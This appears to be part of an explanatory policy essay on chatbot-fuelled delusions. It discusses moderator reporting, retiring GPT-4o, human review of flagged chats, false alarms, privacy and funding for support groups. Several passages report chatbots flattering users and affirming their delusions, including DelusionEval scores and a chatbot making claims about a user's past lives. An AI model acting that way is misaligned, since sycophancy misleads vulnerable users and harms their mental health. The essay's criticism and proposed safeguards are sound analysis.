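Moderators could help AI developers without identifying anyone. In mid-2025, moderators at LessWrong and r/accelerate both noticed more posts from people with apparent AI delusions. If OpenAI had given a dozen moderators an email address for reporting new patterns, it might have learned about some of this sooner. This would cost little and wouldn't involve reading anyone's private chats. Moderators could also describe problems that a company's software isn't designed to detect, including ones that nobody has named yet.

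### Preparing users before a model disappears

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o. Users objected that the new model was colder, according to New York Times coverage that Kirgis and colleagues cite. The day after the launch, TechCrunch reported that Sam Altman was bringing GPT-4o back. Lopez linked a decline in posts about AI sentience that month to the withdrawal, though some users had already saved their chatbot's persona to use on another model. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o.

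There was a good safety case for replacing GPT-4o, which behaved much worse than GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app. But the change may have felt like a death to someone in a relationship with a persona. The model's quick return could also have persuaded people that protest would bring a persona back, a belief that won't help them much if the company still plans to retire the model.

Communities that lost forums and accounts offer some guidance on changing or closing a service. One woman with an eating disorder missed the old posts that had served as her diary, so users should be able to keep their conversations. Another felt rejected by the helpline number that came with her account closure, so a company could mention support well before the last day and explain plainly what will change and why. Forums for people with AI companions would also need warning, because their moderators will spend the week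 after the change answering distressed members.

It is harder to decide how closely a replacement model should resemble the old one. Imitating the old persona may soften the loss, but it could also continue a delusion. If the user shares old transcripts, the new model also starts with a record of the old one agreeing with the user, like those in DelusionEval. It would be safer for the new model to discuss the old conversations without claiming to be the same character. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of this makes a model's withdrawal easier to bear.

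### Who reads the conversations that software flags?

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said that a small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others. The team could ban accounts, and the company might contact the police if someone was in imminent danger. OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, out of respect for users' privacy. Trusted Contact later added human review for some conversations about suicide.

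The Pulitzer Center investigation *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with disturbing content among millions of messages. A woman identified as Sarah said the work had felt like reading people's diaries for a living. OpenAI's announcements also describe small teams. The investigation does not necessarily contradict the company's one-hour aim for Trusted Contact notifications, because OpenAI could meet that aim for people who have signed up while other flagged conversations wait much longer.

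Extending human review to delusions would require far more reviewers. OpenAI would need nearly 1,200 working full-time to spend five minutes on each of the roughly 560,000 weekly users implied by its 0.07% estimate. Software would have to select a small fraction of those users for review, and it would miss people.

Safeguards for teenagers give another reason for caution. In October 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that protections OpenAI had promised in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as described, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reports a failure in the alerts that OpenAI used as the basis for Trusted Contact. An alert system that fails can be worse than none, because relatives may be less watchful if they think a company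 will warn them.

### Privacy, false alarms and unusual beliefs

Many of these measures require software or staff to examine conversations that users consider private. Techdirt objects that understandable anger over Adam Raine's death led OpenAI to announce plans to "spy on user conversations and report them to law enforcement". That description is harsh, since the policy reserved police referrals for imminent threats to other people. But people who expect a stranger to read their conversations may stop mentioning suicide. Monitoring also makes a persecutory delusion partly true, because the person's conversations really are being examined.

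Developers can avoid some of this by checking what the chatbot writes, without diagnosing the user. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. That doesn't prove the tools were running during the conversations, but it suggests that software can detect the problem from the chatbot's messages.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the software responds. If it wrongly flags a novelist as having lost touch with reality and the chatbot becomes less flattering, the novelist loses very little. If it messages the novelist's mother, the mistake could damage their relationship. Responding with fresh assessments and stories about other users therefore makes sense even when the software is often wrong. Alerts to other people need much stronger evidence and a human check, and police referrals need even more.

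A cautious chatbot could also become condescending about religion or New Age ideas. Small believes in past lives and has long been interested in them, but OPB reports that she says she never asked ChatGPT for role-play or for stories about her own. A chatbot can discuss reincarnation with her respectfully without claiming to know how old her soul is. Limiting only what the chatbot claims to know would leave users free to believe what they like, and would still allow fiction when they clearly ask for it.

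### Who should pay?

If developers only add a link to Human Line, its volunteers will have to support the people who follow it. If one in a thousand of those 560,000 people applied to join each week, the group would get 560 applicants a week, more than its entire membership by any published count. Moderators would spend almost 190 hours a week on 20-minute admission calls alone.

Developers should bear most of this burden, because they profit from the product and decide how it behaves. They have also sometimes been slow to act on their own research. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a March 2025 study of heavy ChatGPT users led OpenAI's safety researchers to suggest break reminders for people in very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small, and the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team. The company took up the idea months later, after reports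 that some users had been badly affected. OpenAI now lists break reminders among its safeguards.

Some of these users would have become ill without a chatbot, so developers don't owe the full cost of these users' care. Reddit and Discord also benefit from the volunteers who moderate their communities, and could pay for training and for someone the moderators can call.

A support group that takes money directly from OpenAI may find it harder to criticise the company or to help a member who wants to sue. Several developers could instead pay into a fund that an independent board distributes. The work on DelusionEval suggests that developers' money doesn't have to lead to results that favour them. OpenAI and Google both supported it, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the higher scores for delusional behaviour.

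Governments have also started to demand changes. In 2025, 42 American states called on AI companies to protect users from sycophancy and "delusional outputs", according to Moore and colleagues. ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) reports that several states later subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Besides reminders that a chatbot isn't human, state officials could require companies to publish how quickly they answer reports of psychological harm, how many reviewers they employ and how their apps perform in outside tests. Moderators and relatives would then know whether anyone was likely to act on their reports.
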